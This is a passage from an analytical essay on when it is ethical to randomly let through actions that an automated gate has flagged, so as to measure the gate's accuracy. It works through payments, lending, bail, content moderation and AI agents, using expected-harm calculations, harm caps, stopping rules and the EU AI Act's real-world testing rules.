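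Equipoise is also plausible further from the threshold when experts have evidence that the predictor is badly calibrated. For instance, if the heart models that Schubert and colleagues tested had been used to block actions, a cardiologist could have cited their reversed ranking of untested patients as a reason to distrust their scores. Lack of data alone is not enough, because Freedman gives no ethical weight to a hunch, and an operator that has never examined its predictor has only a hunch that it might be wrong. Someone other than the operator should choose the experts, because the operator has an interest in finding ones who will disagree.

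Equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better, can hardly exist when an action is confidently predicted to cause grave harm. Even a low probability of harm can rule it out. If an action could cause a $100 million loss and blocking it wrongly costs $1,000, blocking is the better choice whenever the probability of the loss is above about 1 in 100,000. Experts whose estimates range from 0.1% to 10% should therefore all favour blocking the action, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

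The formula adds up losses that fall on different people. An operator that counts only its own lost fees will set c too low and block too much, and one that ignores the shops' losses will set h too low. Even when the total is balanced, the shop that loses $50 may not think sparing somebody else an inconvenience makes up for it.

### Consent, compensation and chance

The people whom a release could hurt have to consent to it. When a blocked payment is let through, the shop carries the risk, so the customer's consent is not enough. A payment company could invite shops to join a release programme, offering to refund every loss and pay a small fee. Shops that attract the most fraud might stay out, in which case the estimates would cover only the shops that joined.

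Full disclosure could ruin the measurement, because thieves would exploit any payment they knew the gate would release. HHS's report allows researchers to withhold some details if doing so is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to inform the subjects later where appropriate. Under that standard, a payment company could tell shops that it releases a small random share of flagged payments, keep the individual draws secret, and report the losses afterwards.

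Lending puts the borrower at risk as well as the lender, because someone who can't repay may end up with debts and a worse credit record. Freedman thinks that a doctor with a decided preference for one treatment, based on more than a hunch, may have to tell the patient. By analogy, a lender should tell an applicant that it would normally refuse the loan based on its model. Disclosure may not be enough for very poor applicants. The Belmont commission warned that an ordinary inducement can become undue influence when a person is especially vulnerable, and someone who can't afford food may accept a loan on almost any terms.

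Compensation works best when the harm is a sum of money and the operator knows who lost it. A $50 refund restores most of what a shop lost on a $50 fraud. No payment makes leaked medical records private again, and nobody can compensate victims they can't identify. Paying for losses also makes an operator take them into account, since a monthly fraud budget costs the operator nothing if the shops bear the losses. But a refund afterwards is not the same as permission beforehand, and is a weak substitute for it when the harm is worse than a small financial loss.

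A random draw is fairer than letting staff choose which actions to release, because similar actions get the same chance of release and nobody can steer the risk towards people they dislike. However, the risk can still fall unequally on the people the actions might harm. If the gate flags 10% of an electronics shop's payments and 1% of a bakery's, a flat release rate will, on average, let through ten times as many flagged payments at the electronics shop for the same number of sales.

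The release formula that minimizes error within a harm budget can add to the imbalance, because it is more likely to release smaller payments. If small payments come mostly from small shops, more of the releases will fall on those shops. The operator should therefore track losses by group and refund those losses.

### Setting expected harm against expected gain

Before any release, an operator can compare

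expected harm = number released × upper bound on the harm rate × severity

with the expected gain from a better threshold. The gain is the chance that the results will change the threshold, multiplied by the saving per action and the number of future actions the change will affect. A release that fails this comparison is hard to defend, but passing it doesn't settle who may bear the loss.

In the first case, a company's analysts disagree with its model about some flagged $50 payments, and the company considers releasing 1,000 of them. It could lose at most $50,000. The gate blocks 15,000 such payments a month. The analysts give a 30% chance that only 5% are fraudulent and a 70% chance that a third are. At 5%, allowing a payment saves $7 on average, because 95% of the time it avoids a wrongful block that costs $10, and 5% of the time it causes a $50 fraud. Allowing them all for six months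 would then save $630,000. If a third are fraudulent, the company keeps blocking and gains nothing, so the expected gain is 30% of $630,000, or $189,000.

In the second case, an operator considers releasing 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $100 million, and the chance of at least one such loss is 63%. If the gate will block another 10,000 similar actions, and each wrongful block costs $1,000, even learning for certain that all 10,000 were harmless would save only $10 million.

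| | Card payments | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number released | 1,000 | 100 |
| Upper bound on harm rate | 100% | 1% |
| Severity | $50 | $100 million |
| Expected harm at that bound | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Worst possible harm | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected gain | $189,000 | at most $10 million |

The operator would also learn very little from letting the dangerous actions proceed. If all 100 proved harmless, the operator could conclude only, by the rule of three, that the harm rate is probably below 3%. Showing that the rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 releases, all of them harmless.

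### Why the calculation can be unstable

The calculation needs an upper bound on the harm rate, but the operator wants to release actions because it doesn't know that rate. For the payments, this hardly matters, because the loss would be $2,500 at a 5% fraud rate and $50,000 at 100%, both well below the expected gain.

Whether it is acceptable to release the dangerous actions depends on their unknown harm rate. The expected loss from 100 releases is $100 million if the rate is 1% and $10,000 if it is one in a million, in which case the gate should not be blocking these actions at all. An operator who thinks the lower rate is 90% likely still faces an expected loss of about $10 million, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the higher rate is right. If the operator gives the higher rate a 1% chance instead, the expected loss falls to about $1 million. Operators cannot tell from a log of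 blocked actions which of these beliefs is reasonable, and one who is keen to run the test can easily choose a belief that permits it.

A cap on severity solves this problem because it limits the loss whatever the harm rate is. If no release can cost more than $50, 1,000 releases can't cost more than $50,000. The cap has to be a real barrier, such as a transaction limit, a restorable backup or a password that opens only one folder. A forecast that losses will stay small isn't a cap, because it could be wrong in the same way as the predictor. Insurance isn't a cap either, because it changes who pays but not how much damage occurs. The operator also needs a cap on the total loss, in case many releases cause harm together.

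Capping the harm limits what the operator can learn. Releasing $50 payments doesn't show how accurate the predictor is on $5,000 ones, and an agent's deletions in a backed-up folder may not resemble its deletions elsewhere. An operator could shrink a risky $100 million transfer to $10,000 and let it through, but that would test the predictor on a different action, which might attract a different kind of thief.

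### How many releases, and when to stop

Releasing 1,000 payments passes the comparison of harm and gain but breaks the Belmont commission's rule that researchers should take only necessary risks. Fifty randomly chosen payments are enough to distinguish a fraud rate of 5% from one of a third. The company can decide in advance to keep blocking if eight or more of the 50 turn out to be fraudulent. If the true rate is one of those two, this test gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Releasing only 50 payments also limits the loss to $2,500.

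A larger sample is justified if the true rate might be close to the break-even rate of 17%. At that rate, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 50 releases and about 1 point with 1,000. But the closer the true rate is to break-even, the less the company loses by choosing the wrong policy, so the extra precision is worth less.

The company can reduce the loss further by releasing one payment at a time and stopping at the eighth fraud, so that it loses at most $400. Stopping there doesn't make the result less reliable, because eight frauds determine the decision whether or not the remaining payments are fraudulent. With a fraud rate of one third, the company would stop after about 24 payments on average.

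With a two-month wait for disputes, releasing one payment at a time could take years. Releasing them in batches of ten would take about ten months. The worst loss would then be $850, if seven frauds had appeared in earlier batches and all ten payments in the next batch were fraudulent. Releasing all 50 at once would take two months but put the full $2,500 at risk.

The operator should also stop if a release causes a kind of harm it hadn't expected, since the cap may have failed. It should stop, too, if too few outcomes are arriving to answer the question, because further releases could then cause harm without producing a useful result. Someone who doesn't need the result should have the authority to enforce these rules, because an analyst who has already used 40 releases will be tempted to ask for ten more.

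### Who is exposed in different fields

| Field | Who could suffer from a release | Can someone cap or undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Shops, cardholders and banks | Usually, through limits and refunds |
| Lending | The lender and the borrower | The lender's loss has a limit; debt may hurt the borrower for years |
| Bail | Victims of new crimes | Not for violence |
| Content moderation | People whom a post targets, and readers | Sometimes, by limiting who sees it |
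| Dangerous biological or cyber requests | Unknown strangers, possibly many | No, once the information is out |
| Agents with real-world access | The user and outside parties | Only within enforced permissions |

Letting flagged actions proceed is easiest to justify for payments and small loans. Stripe, Monedo and the South African lender have randomly allowed some flagged transactions, each with a known maximum value.

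In the trial of the Public Safety Assessment, criminal justice researchers randomized only whether the judge saw the risk score, so no defendant was released by chance alone. This protects the public better than random release, but it doesn't measure the score's accuracy. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) points out that a defendant who was arrested again was randomized again, and that the judge's earlier decision could affect the chance of another arrest.

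Within content moderation, whether it is acceptable to let a flagged post through depends on the kind of post. A platform could restore a borderline joke for a thousand readers, watch for complaints and remove it again. It could not do the same with a stolen intimate photograph, because anyone who sees it can copy it, and the person in it has not agreed to have it shown.

Randomly letting requests through is indefensible when they could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, because the operator can't cap the damage, find the victims or take back the answer. Wrongful refusals do hurt legitimate researchers and defenders, but the operator can instead check who they are and give them access.

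An operator can reasonably let an agent make a flagged edit to a user's own backed-up file if the user has agreed. It can't reasonably let the agent send a flagged message or make a flagged change to another organization's system, because the people affected are outside the operator's control and may never find out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing some AI systems on real people, similar to those that ethicists apply to trials. Article 60 covers testing outside "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised programmes. It originally applied to high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes scoring people's creditworthiness but exempts financial fraud detection.

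According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, a law firm's copy of the article, the provider must meet these conditions among others:

- A national authority approves a testing plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit permission.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
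- Qualified people oversee the test, and the provider protects subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- The provider can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- After a serious incident, the provider reports it and takes immediate steps to reduce the danger, or else suspends or ends the test.
- The provider is liable under existing law for any damage.

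Subjects must also give informed consent in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the provider must explain: the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case, the test must not have any negative effect on the subjects, which would rule out releasing a flagged action that could harm them.

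These rules fit randomized release imperfectly. They apply before a provider puts a system on the market or into service, so they don't directly authorize releasing actions from a gate already in use. They require consent from the test's subjects, but a third party harmed by a released action may not count as a subject. Reversing a decision also doesn't always reverse its consequences. A provider can withdraw an approval, for example, but not a message that someone has already read.

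In 2026, a European Union law known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. It left the consent rules in Article 61 and the list of conditions in Article 60 unchanged, but extended Article 60 to AI systems covered by some of the EU's product-safety laws. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The postponement applies to Chapter III, so it doesn't affect the testing rules, which are in Chapter VI.

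The bigger change is a new Article 60a for products under a separate group of laws, including those on cars and aircraft. Member states may now allow real-world tests of AI in these products if they first adopt a framework for the tests. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent, oversight and liability, but Article 60a omits the requirement that providers can reverse and disregard the system's decisions. It does require a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so a member state could still insist on reversibility.

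### Conditions for a defensible release

Releasing flagged actions is defensible when an operator can meet all of these conditions:

1. An enforced cap limits the harm from each release and from the whole programme, and someone can reverse the harm or repair it in full.
2. No substitute, such as expert review or a contained test, would answer the question well enough.
3. The people at risk have consented, or the harm is a small financial loss that the operator will refund.
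4. People who don't benefit from the result have approved the plan.
5. The operator has fixed its stopping rules in advance.
6. The sample is large enough to change a decision, and no larger.

A company that releases 50 disputed $50 payments and refunds the shops can meet all six conditions. A lender can also meet them if it makes small loans to informed applicants near its cutoff and can protect those who fail to repay from lasting damage. An operator can't meet the first condition for the 100 actions that might each cost $100 million, and meeting the other five wouldn't make up for that.

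Anyone who believes it's wrong to impose even a small risk on others without asking would still object, because they wouldn't accept refunds as a substitute for consent. Freedman's argument also supports a stricter rule than the third condition. If every competent analyst agreed that a group of payments was mostly fraudulent, he would presumably see no honest disagreement for a trial to settle, even if the shops had consented and the company paid for everything.

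Others would say the conditions are too strict because they protect the people a release might harm more carefully than the people a block is known to harm. If a gate keeps blocking a scientist's legitimate requests as too dangerous, she may have no way to prove that it is wrong, because the only conclusive test would be to let the requests proceed, and nobody should run that test.
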